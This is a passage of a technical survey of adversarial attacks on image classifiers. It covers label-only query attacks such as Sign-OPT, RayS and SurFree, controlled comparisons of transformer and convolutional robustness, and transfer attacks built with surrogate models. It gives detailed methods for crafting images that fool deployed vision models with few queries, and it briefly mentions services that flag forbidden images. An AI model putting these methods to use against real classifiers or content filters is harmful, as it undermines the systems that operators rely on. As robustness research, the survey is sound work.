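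### What the convergence result assumes

At the nearest boundary point, the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. Let rₜ be the cosine of the angle between xₜ − x and the true normal, which is 1 at such a point. For steps of length ‖xₜ − x‖ · t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ 1 − rₜ ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The proof assumes two classes, a twice-differentiable S whose gradient changes at a bounded rate and stays away from zero on the boundary, and an attacker who knows the exact gradient and lands exactly on the boundary. A label attacker has neither advantage. The attack also uses q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes.

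A separate theorem shows that the cosine between the estimator's average and the true normal is at least 1 − 9L²σ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²), where L limits how fast the gradient changes. The bias therefore vanishes as σ shrinks, but σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d as d grows. The paper does not combine the two theorems into a convergence rate for the actual attack, which uses noisy estimates. And a point with rₜ = 1 may be only a local minimum.

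### Minimising the distance along a direction

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) turned the label-only attack into an optimization problem with a continuous objective. For a direction θ, let D(θ) be the smallest λ > 0 for which the victim model misclassifies x + λθ/‖θ‖. A small change in θ usually changes D(θ) only slightly, even though the label changes abruptly. The paper's attack, OPT, measures D(θ) with a binary search and estimates its gradient by finite differences. Because OPT needs only labels, it also works on decision trees, which have no gradient.

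If the gradient of D changes at a bounded rate and the binary searches are accurate enough, OPT provably needs on the order of d/η² rounds to bring that gradient down to size η on average. Attacks with exact scores need the same order of rounds, but OPT's binary searches add queries. In practice they add many, because each gradient estimate uses 20 random directions and each direction needs its own search.

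*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced each of these searches with a single query. The attacker turns θ slightly towards a random vector u and queries the image at the old distance D(θ). A wrong label means the boundary is closer in the new direction, and the correct label means it is further away. Sign-OPT gives each of 200 random vectors a sign based on its result, adds them up, uses the sum to turn θ towards a closer boundary, and measures D again.

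On ResNet-50, the average ℓ2 distortion after 30,000 queries was 2.99 for Sign-OPT, 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached 1.21, below the 1.51 of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Sign-OPT's theorem, however, guarantees nothing useful for ImageNet images. It assumes that D is smooth with a bounded gradient, and that the estimation noise is symmetric with a single peak. Under these assumptions, the expected gradient after T rounds with Q directions is at most of order √(d/T) + d/√Q. For an ImageNet image and Q = 200, the second term is about 10,600 before constants, and more rounds do not reduce it.

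ARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, adds momentum by estimating the gradient at a point slightly ahead on the current path. They prove that, for an idealised version, the gap to the minimum shrinks as 1/T² if D is smooth and convex. But D is not convex even for the straight boundary in the example above, so the case for ARS-OPT rests on its experiments. D equals 4 at θ = (0.6, 0.8) and 6.67 at θ = (10, 0), while at their midpoint, (5.3, 0.4), it is 6.07, which is above the average of 5.33.

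### RayS and its successors

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients for attacks under an ℓ∞ budget. As in Square Attack, successful perturbations tend to shift every value by the full amount, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs in one block at a time. After each flip, it queries the model once at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, RayS discards the flip. Otherwise, it measures the new distance with a binary search. The blocks halve in size at each stage. Some other label-only attacks follow the patches of a vision transformer instead.

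Chen and Gu prove that a version of RayS that flips one sign at a time will, given enough queries, reach a point where no single flip helps, though other combinations of signs may still be better. They also used RayS to check defences, and on one of them accuracy was up to 28 percentage points lower than under PGD, a standard white-box attack, which suggests that the defence masks gradients.

Among later attacks, *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same distance instead of measuring the boundary precisely along each. DPAttack, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), saves them by starting from a better direction. It draws a pattern from the frequencies in the clean image and then flips whole runs of entries that share the same sign. On ResNet-50, its starting direction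 reached the boundary at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, a version with a block size chosen in advance fooled the model on 20.5% of images within five queries, so much of DPAttack's advantage comes from its starting direction.

Finding a usable starting direction is much harder in a targeted attack. An ℓ2 attacker can always start on the straight line to an image of the target class. RayS keeps only the sign of each difference between the two images, so its path may miss the target class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GuidedRay*, using a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Only 10.1% of the directions derived from images of the target class reached that class at any distance, compared with 0.5% of those derived from other images. GuidedRay generates many different candidate directions from target images and checks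 each with one query. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared on three datasets, at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries.

### Geometric methods

In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) observed that the boundary usually curves little near natural images, and treated it as flat. *SurFree* (2020) makes the same assumption but doesn't estimate a normal. If the boundary is flat, the line from the original to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. By Thales' theorem, that nearest point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to any known boundary point in the same plane. In the example above, the semicircle between (0, 0) and (6.67, 0) passes through (2.4, 3.2), so a single binary search along it finds the nearest boundary point.

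An image has many more dimensions, and SurFree searches a plane containing the original image, the current boundary point and a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. Projecting the normal of a flat boundary onto this plane shows that, if the perturbation is k times as long as the minimum, searching the plane shortens it by a fraction of about (k² − 1)/(2d) on average, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 150,528, this is 0.5% when k = 40 and 0.001% when k = 2. Purely random planes therefore help most early in the search, when k is large.

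According to *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), *CGBA* (2023) uses the estimated normal to choose the plane. Its semicircle runs from the correctly classified original to a misclassified point, so it must cross the boundary even if the boundary curves, and every crossing is closer to the original than the misclassified point is. A variant, CGBA-H, follows the semicircle differently to suit more strongly curved boundaries. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) run the same search on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. They add only the difference between two rebuilt images to the original, which avoids most of the blur from rebuilding. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report perturbations six times smaller than those of earlier methods, but the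 attacker needs a trained autoencoder.

### How distortion falls as queries rise

All results in the table are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. ARS-OPT-S is ARS-OPT with its random directions drawn at 56 by 56 pixels.

| Attack | Victim model | Norm and measure | Queries | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | ResNet-50 | ℓ2, median | 1,000 / 20,000 | 36.86 / 2.71 | Chen and colleagues |
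| OPT | ResNet-50 | ℓ2, median | 1,000 / 20,000 | 33.60 / 5.26 | Chen and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | ResNet-50 | ℓ2, median | 1,000 / 20,000 | 9.75 / 0.84 | Chen and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean | 2,000 / 10,000 | 44.53 / 11.65 | Xu and colleagues |
| Sign-OPT | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean | 2,000 / 10,000 | 48.23 / 8.79 | Xu and colleagues |
| SurFree | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean | 2,000 / 10,000 | 38.48 / 13.82 | Xu and colleagues |
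| CGBA-H | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean | 2,000 / 10,000 | 15.12 / 4.10 | Xu and colleagues |
| ARS-OPT-S | Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean | 2,000 / 10,000 | 25.02 / 3.92 | Xu and colleagues |
| RayS | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, success within 0.05 | 100 / 1,000 | 25.0% / 89.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| DPAttack | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, success within 0.05 | 100 / 1,000 | 66.0% / 97.5% | Liu and colleagues |

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale, and 0.84 corresponds to about half a step. Targeted attacks are much slower. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted median was still 10.95. Chen and colleagues suspect that a poorly chosen starting image can trap the search in a bad local minimum.

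The attacks stop making progress where their assumptions about the boundary fail. HopSkipJump needs the boundary to be nearly flat only in a tiny region around the current point, while SurFree and GeoDA need it to be nearly flat all the way to the boundary point closest to the original input. SurFree does better than HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries but worse at 10,000. On Swin, a vision transformer, GeoDA's mean distortion fell only from 36.92 to 19.12 between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's fell from 45.86 to 10.64. OPT and Sign-OPT need D to vary smoothly, but D jumps if a slight change in direction makes the ray miss a small misclassified pocket. RayS needs at least one of the sign patterns it searches to give a good solution.

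The choice of search space can matter more than any of these assumptions. QEBA is essentially HopSkipJump with the normal estimated in a smaller space, for example at low resolution. On Inception-v4, it reached a mean distortion of 3.66 after 10,000 queries, compared with 11.65 for HopSkipJump. Momentum does not explain the low figure for ARS-OPT-S in the table, because ARS-OPT, which uses momentum without the low-resolution directions, reached 9.30, slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Momentum helps more in targeted attacks on Swin, where ARS-OPT reached 6.96 after 20,000 queries, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT. Surrogate gradients reduce the distortion further in many of the untargeted tests.

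In tests by Xu and colleagues, the best ℓ2 attacks without a surrogate were QEBA, CGBA-H and ARS-OPT-S, with ARS-OPT-S clearly ahead on Swin. For untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, the best results come from the successors of RayS. Both rankings come from teams testing their own methods, and the baseline results are not always reliable. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distortion on ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within a budget of 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that it met that budget on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries, and on 23% after 3,000. The success rate cannot fall during a single run, so Liu and colleagues' two figures must come from separate runs, and the gap between the two papers is too large for chance alone. Query counts also give every query equal weight, although when a service flags forbidden images, some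 queries are much more damaging to the attacker than others.

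## Controlled comparisons of image transformers and convolutional networks

Researchers developed most query attacks by testing them on convolutional networks. If such an attack does badly against a vision transformer, the reason may be that attention resists small perturbations, that the attack suits transformers poorly, or that the transformer was trained better than the convolutional network. Few experiments rule out the last two explanations, and most of those that come close use white-box attacks.

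### Removing noise patch by patch

In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) added random noise to images until a vision transformer misclassified them, as a label-only attack might. They then measured each patch's sensitivity, defined as the smallest fraction of its noise that can remain while the model still misclassifies the image. A sensitivity of 0 means the attacker can remove all of the patch's noise, while 1 means any reduction restores the correct label. On a small transformer, sensitivity varied greatly across the image, and many patches needed no noise. Boundary Attack reduces the noise everywhere at once, so a few sensitive patches can make it reject a step that would have removed unnecessary noise elsewhere.

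Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR) treats the patches separately. On a 224 by 224 image it works as follows.

1. Divide the noisy image into 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels.
2. Take the square with the most noise, restore its original pixels and query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. Otherwise put the noise back and mark the square as sensitive.
4. When every square is either clean or marked, halve the side of the squares, clear the marks and start again. Stop after the 7 by 7 squares.

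The whole procedure averaged 203 queries on VGG-19, a convolutional network, and 247 on ViT-S/16, a transformer. PAR can only keep or erase the noise in a square, so Shi and colleagues then refine the result with another label-only attack.

The 18 victim models were eight convolutional networks and ten transformers or hybrids that put convolutional layers in front of a transformer. The ImageNet images were ones that every model classified correctly. Most runs with a stated budget allowed 1,000 queries. On ViT-S/16, starting from PAR's output reduced the median ℓ2 distortion from 21.5 to 11.1 for Boundary Attack and from 65.8 to 14.6 for HopSkipJump.

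PAR helps about as much against convolutional networks as against transformers. It reduced the median noise from 58.6 to 9.2 on ResNet-101 and from 96.3 to 15.1 on ViT-S/16, in both cases to 16% of the starting value. The transformer therefore had its advantage before the search began, because it took more random noise to make it err. This advantage is closer to ordinary tolerance of poor images than to resistance against an attacker.

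The advantage also doesn't extend to all transformers. Two tiny transformers ended with median distortions of about 5.4, below all four convolutional networks tested on the same dataset, which ranged from 6.3 to 10.1. The size of the gap depends on the average used. ViT-S/16 needed 1.6 times as much distortion as ResNet-101 by the median but 2.9 times as much by the mean, because some images were very hard to attack on the transformer.

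### An attack that follows the patch grid

*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) presents AdvViT, an attack designed for transformers that also needs only labels. AdvViT cuts the image into 16 by 16 patches and rewrites each colour of each patch as a sum of 256 wave patterns, from low to high frequency. It changes only the nine lowest-frequency patterns, which leaves 5,292 numbers to search (196 patches × 3 colours × 9 patterns) instead of 150,528. It changes patches with more varied pixels more, because people notice changes less there. AdvViT searches with Sign-OPT, and a version called AdvViT+ uses the improved Sign-OPT+.

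Zhou and colleagues attacked eight models with 100 ImageNet images. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers. DeiT is designed to train well on less data, and Swin computes attention within small windows. The letters T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base. An attack succeeded if it fooled the model with an ℓ2 distortion below 5. A distortion of 5 is a typical change of about 3.3 steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale. The tuning runs allowed 4,000 queries. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate that any one of the eight attacks reached on each model.

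| Victim model | Type | Sign-OPT | SurFree | AdvViT+ | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 67% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 85% | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| DeiT-T | transformer | 24% | 68% | 84% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 11% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 21% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 22% | 47% | 70% | 70% |
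| Swin-S | transformer | 16% | 51% | 34% | 51% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 18% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

DeiT-S looks far more robust than ResNet-50 under Sign-OPT but less robust under AdvViT+. The AdvViT+ gap is 14 points, which is only about twice its standard error with 100 images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that transformers seemed safer partly because researchers had tested them with attacks made for convolutional networks.

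A real attacker can pick whichever attack works best on the victim, so the last column is the fairest comparison. The best attack fooled ResNet-50, DeiT-S and Swin-T, which have 22 to 28 million parameters, on 70%, 72% and 70% of images. The larger transformers are harder to fool. VGG-16 is larger still, with 138 million parameters, yet the best attack fooled it on 85% of images. But it is an older design and less accurate on clean images, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. The near-tie among the three smaller models also depends on the 5.0 threshold. The lowest median distortion that any attack reached was 2.5 on ResNet-50, 3.4 on DeiT-S and 3.6 on Swin-T, which favours the transformers.

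It is less clear why AdvViT+ works. On DeiT-T, blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gave a mean distortion of 3.2, while blocks of 8 or 20 pixels gave about 3.7. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower distortion to the blocks matching the model's own patches. But the test changes block size and alignment together, so separating their effects would require testing 16-pixel blocks shifted off the model's grid. On Swin-T, which uses patches of 4 by 4 pixels, AdvViT+ still had a success rate of 70%, compared with 53% for Sign-OPT+.

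### Five architectures in one benchmark

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of query attacks and implements 29 of them. It tested untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on five normally trained models (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T), using 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. A label-only attack counted as a failure if it needed more than 10,000 queries.

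For most attacks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T were the hardest to fool, and ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were the easiest. Against some attacks, including Sign-OPT and Bandits, Inception-v3 was at least as hard to fool as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several ideas from transformers, such as cutting the image into patches at the start, but does not use attention. It ranked alongside ViT-B/16, which suggests that newer design and training explain the ranking better than attention does.

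The benchmark did not match the models in size or training. It also measured difficulty as the average number of queries divided by the success rate, so attacks with different query counts and success rates can get the same score. For example, an attack that averages 2,000 queries and succeeds on 80% of images scores 2,500, and so does one that averages 1,000 queries and succeeds on 40%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the ranking to the shape of the decision boundaries, which looked smoother in the harder models and more fragmented in ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They drew these boundaries on a flat slice through three random images, a very small sample of a 150,528-dimensional space. Smoother boundaries could still be part of the reason, since images far from a boundary also took more queries in the benchmark.

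The differences in robustness disappeared when attackers had white-box access. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families in this setting, and none was robust.

### The early case for transformers

The claim that transformers are more robust rests mainly on white-box tests from 2021. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked public models with PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that some of these models still classified correctly. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

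| Victim model | Type | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 55.4 | 48.1 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 48.9 | 39.8 | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | transformer | 63.4 | 59.8 | 8.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | transformer | 46.6 | 20.4 | 0.1 |
| Swin-S | transformer | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
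| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 26.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

At the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, the plain ViT models clearly did better than the convolutional networks. But this budget is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole steps, so an attacker who uploads such files can't use a perturbation this small. At ε = 0.005, just over one step, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every model in the table to below 1%, except the one trained with SAM.

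The models' ranking also depends on the strength of the attack. Swin-S scores 12 points higher than ResNet50-32x4d under PGD but 5 points lower under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Testing with PGD alone would have ranked all the transformers in the table above ResNet50-32x4d.

Shao and colleagues also computed guarantees with randomised smoothing, which removes noise from many noisy copies of an image, classifies them and takes a vote. If the majority is large enough, then with high probability no perturbation up to a certain ℓ2 length can change the result, even if the attacker knows the weights. At a length of 0.5, the guarantee covered 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50. However, the noise-removal step worked better for the transformer. Before any attack, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of the noisy images correctly and ResNet-50 47.8%. The guarantee covered 61% of the images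 that ViT-S/16 classified correctly and 56% of those that ResNet-50 did, so most of the gap comes from accuracy on noisy images.

Their black-box evidence comes from a transfer test with FGSM, a white-box attack that takes a single gradient step on the surrogate model. Adversarial inputs made on convolutional networks rarely fooled the transformers, while those made on transformers fooled other models more often. Transfer was strongest between models of similar structure, so the low rates from convolutional networks to transformers could reflect the choice of surrogate as much as the transformers' robustness.

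Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of attacks. Except in the slowest tests, they used 1,000 images that all ten models classified correctly. They concluded that plain or hybrid transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, though their results for individual attacks are more mixed. They class T2T-ViT and TNT, transformers with extra components that capture local detail, as hybrids.

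| Attack | Access | Norm and budget | Most robust | Position of the ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | white-box | ℓ1, 400 | ViT-L, T2T-ViT-24, TNT-S | behind these three |
| Carlini and Wagner | white-box | ℓ2, no fixed budget | ViT-L | ahead of T2T-ViT-14 |
| PGD | white-box | ℓ2, 2 | hybrids | behind the plain ViTs |
| PGD | white-box | ℓ∞, 1/255 | ViT-S | ahead of ViT-B, level with ViT-L |
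| FGSM | white-box | ℓ∞, 1/255 | hybrids | ahead of ViT-S and ViT-B |
| RayS | 2,000 label queries | ℓ∞, 8/255 | T2T-ViT-24 | behind the hybrids |

No model ranks first in all six rows, and in three of them the ResNets beat at least one transformer. The PGD attacks were also weak, because they took only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. A pixel value therefore reached the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction.

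Even an image change that involves no search can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. Aldahdooh and colleagues mixed the colour channels of each image with fixed random weights. This fooled ViT-S, the most robust model under the ℓ∞ version of PGD, on 22.6% of images, compared with 11.9% for ResNet-50.

### Matching size and training

The public models in these studies differ in much more than architecture. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for example, compared plain ViTs pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with convolutional networks trained only on the standard version. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which is of similar size, and training both with the same optimiser, settings and data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

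*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarizes a comparison in which ResNet-50 and a transformer were about equally robust to PGD and AutoAttack once ResNet-50 was trained with the transformer's recipe, including its strong augmentation. The transformer's earlier advantage had come from mismatched experiments. PGD is a white-box attack and AutoAttack is mostly white-box, so the result provides little evidence about how many black-box queries either model would withstand.

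Transformers kept an advantage on unusual images that no attacker had designed. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S did about as well as ResNet-101, which is nearly twice its size, and sometimes better, on corrupted pictures, pictures in altered styles and naturally difficult photographs. This fits the PAR results, where ViT-S/16 tolerated more random noise than the convolutional networks, but the search removed the same share of that noise for both.

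Shao and colleagues object that a shared training recipe may suit one architecture better than another, so they compared models tuned separately by their designers. This is a reasonable way to choose between finished models, but it can't show why one is more robust, and their own results suggest that training matters. ViT-B/16, ViT-B/16 with SAM and DeiT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture and 87 million parameters each, but their accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 was 39.8%, 59.8% and 20.4%, respectively. Training alone thus produced a 39-point range, larger than the 35-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d.

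More training data does not explain the differences. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy in the same test, less than the 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d, which was trained only on ImageNet.

### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute the robustness of transformers to the features they learn. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Convolutional networks rely more than transformers do on the fine detail, which a faint perturbation can easily disturb.

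One experiment used white-box PGD perturbations with ε = 0.01, filtered to keep only some of their frequencies. When only the high frequencies were kept, ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of images correctly and ResNet50-32x4d only 3.3%. When only the low frequencies were kept, ViT-B/16 classified 55.8% correctly and ResNet50-32x4d 59.0%. Adding convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 reduced its accuracy under the high-frequency perturbations to 7.3%, which supports the view that convolution makes models more vulnerable to them.

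Aldahdooh and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested JPEG compression, which discards mostly high frequencies, as a defence. On images attacked with PGD at 4/255, compression reduced the error rate of ResNet-50 from 98.7% to 27.9%, but that of ViT-B only from 99.5% to 90.2%. The perturbations against the transformer evidently did not depend on fine detail. Compression gave ResNet-50 little protection against an attack that took such processing into account, which brought its error rate back to 85.4%. However, they describe the perturbations against ResNet-50 as concentrated in the low frequencies, based on the spectra of sample images, which is hard to reconcile with how much compression reduced its error rate.

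Both experiments start from attacks on pixel values, which tend to produce high-frequency noise. They show what happens when part of a finished perturbation is removed, but they do not search for the most damaging low-frequency perturbation. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) ran that search with white-box access in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their attack uses gradients to change the magnitudes, the phases or the pixel values, while keeping the difference from the original image small.

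The pixel attack was most effective on the ResNets, while the phase attack was most effective on the ViTs and Swin-B. DeiT-S behaved like a ResNet, probably because it was trained with a convolutional network as its teacher. A version trained without the teacher was most vulnerable to the phase attack, like the ViTs and Swin-B. Limiting the phase changes to high frequencies strengthened the attack on ResNet-50 but made it least effective on ViT-B.

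Kim and colleagues also combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the photograph that supplied the phases, while ResNet-50 did so for 2.0%. Transformers are thus vulnerable to changes in phase, the information they rely on most. The frequency explanation covers which kind of perturbation fools each architecture, but it does not imply that transformers are more robust overall.

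The ranking in this study also depended on perturbation size. When the attacks often succeeded, the transformers were generally more vulnerable than the ResNets to phase and magnitude changes and equally or less vulnerable to pixel changes. When the typical change fell below about one step per value, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to phase and magnitude changes, but the ResNets were less robust than all the transformers to pixel changes.

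The AdvViT experiments provide some black-box evidence for the same pattern. Moving the Sign-OPT search from single pixels to low-frequency components within each patch raised the success rate from 11% to 47% on DeiT-S and from 22% to 44% on Swin-T, but lowered it from 67% to 50% on ResNet-50 and from 85% to 66% on VGG-16. The smaller search space cannot fully explain the gains on the transformers, because it should have helped against all four models. Low-frequency searches can still work on convolutional networks, as QEBA's results on Inception-v4 show.

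### The missing query experiment

Studies that use query attacks to compare transformers and convolutional networks matched on both size and training appear to be rare, including for backbones from 2025 and 2026. Zhou and colleagues used query attacks on models that were similar in size but trained differently. Bai and colleagues matched both size and training, but mainly used gradient-based attacks. Newer papers on query attacks include transformers, but usually to compare the attacks. For example, Xu and colleagues found that HopSkipJump produced images with similar distortion against Swin and Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, but the two models were not matched on both size and training.

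White-box results cannot fill this gap because, at the usual perturbation sizes, gradient attacks fool almost every ordinarily trained model on almost every image. Two such models could still differ several-fold in the number of queries an attacker needs, which matters to a service that charges for queries or limits them. To measure that difference, researchers would have to run several query attacks, including some designed for each architecture, on pairs of models trained as Bai and colleagues trained theirs, and report success at several query limits and perturbation sizes.

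## How attacks built on one model carry over to another

The surrogate in a transfer attack can be a public model or one that the attacker trains on similar data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained the surrogate and victim models on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits and never queried the victim. Their attacks also use the whole perturbation budget to push each image well past the surrogate's decision boundary, because an image that barely crosses it may still be on the correct side of the victim's.

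### Gradient alignment

Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image and g the gradient of the victim's. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the attacker's best small step on the surrogate is εĝ/‖ĝ‖. To first order, it raises the victim's loss by

ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would gain ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers.

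Under an ℓ∞ budget, the result depends on where the signs of the two models' gradients agree and how large the victim's gradient entries are at those positions. If each model's loss is a weighted sum of two inputs and the surrogate has weights (3, 1), the attacker's best step is ε(1, 1), which raises the surrogate's loss by 3ε + ε = 4ε. For a victim with weights (1, 3), the same step raises the loss by ε + 3ε = 4ε, as much as any white-box attack could, although the cosine between the gradients is only 0.6. For a victim with weights (1, −3), the loss changes by ε − 3ε = −2ε, so the attack makes an error less likely. This victim's gradient is perpendicular to the surrogate's, so an ℓ2 step along (3, 1) would have left its loss unchanged.

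Even weak alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's is useful in high dimensions. An attacker using NES on a 150,528-value image needs about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, to estimate the victim's gradient with a cosine of 0.1, according to the formula √(n/d). A surrogate whose gradient has that cosine with the victim's gives an equally well-aligned direction without any queries.

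Demontis and colleagues identify two other factors. The first is the size of the victim's loss gradient, ‖g‖ in the formula. A victim with a steep loss is easier to fool from any surrogate. The second is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data. A very flexible model can have peaks in its loss that no other model shares, and an attack that climbs one of them doesn't raise the loss of other models. Simpler models, trained with a penalty on large weights, typically made better surrogates.

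The cosine at the original image is not enough to predict transfer, because the gradients change direction as the attack alters the image. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on targeted transfer of the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs. C and k depend on how well the attack works on the surrogate, the two models' ordinary error rates and their smoothness, which measures how slowly their gradients change. Perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, because two jagged boundaries can run very close together and still have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere. Since S is a worst case over all inputs, the bound cannot predict success rates on ordinary photographs.

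*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) applies a similar bound to surrogates trained on adversarial examples. Mild adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps attacks transfer. As the training gets stronger, the surrogate's gradients become less like those of an ordinary victim model, and this eventually outweighs the benefit of smoothness.

### Why gradients align

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this transfer to the training data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them to fool one model can also fool another.

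In the main experiment, researchers altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned each to a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, every label looked wrong. A new classifier trained on these images still scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. In a second test, every image of one class received the same wrong label. The visible content then pointed to the wrong answer, so a classifier could only have learned the correct classes from the perturbations, and it still scored 43.7%.

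A second experiment trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The shared-features account predicts this, but with only five architectures, general similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) limits the claim by reporting that the faint patterns were useful to models trained with labels but nearly useless to models trained by three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between training methods. The patterns therefore seem to depend on the training task as well as the data, so a surrogate trained on the same photographs but for a different task may work poorly.

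*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a related explanation. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so changing one feature also changes others. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, and models with similar arrangements have similar weaknesses. The evidence comes from small models with a deliberately narrow layer, and the paper concludes that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

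### Momentum and random transformations

An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient for many steps starts to exploit quirks of that one model. This resembles overfitting, with the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test. Momentum reduces it by averaging over steps:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + s · sign(mₜ₊₁)).

Here s is the step length, μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and clipping keeps the image within the budget. Dividing each new gradient by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) stops a single large gradient from dominating. Directions that persist across steps add up, while those caused by local irregularities in the surrogate's loss tend to cancel.

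Random transformations average over versions of the image instead. At each step, the attacker replaces the gradient with

(1/M) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(Rⱼ(x)), y),

where f is the surrogate and each Rⱼ is a random change, such as resizing and padding, a small shift or a change to the image's frequencies. A perturbation that works only at exact pixel positions contributes little to this average. Each transformed copy also makes the surrogate behave like a slightly different model, so the attacker gets some of the benefit of extra surrogates from one network.

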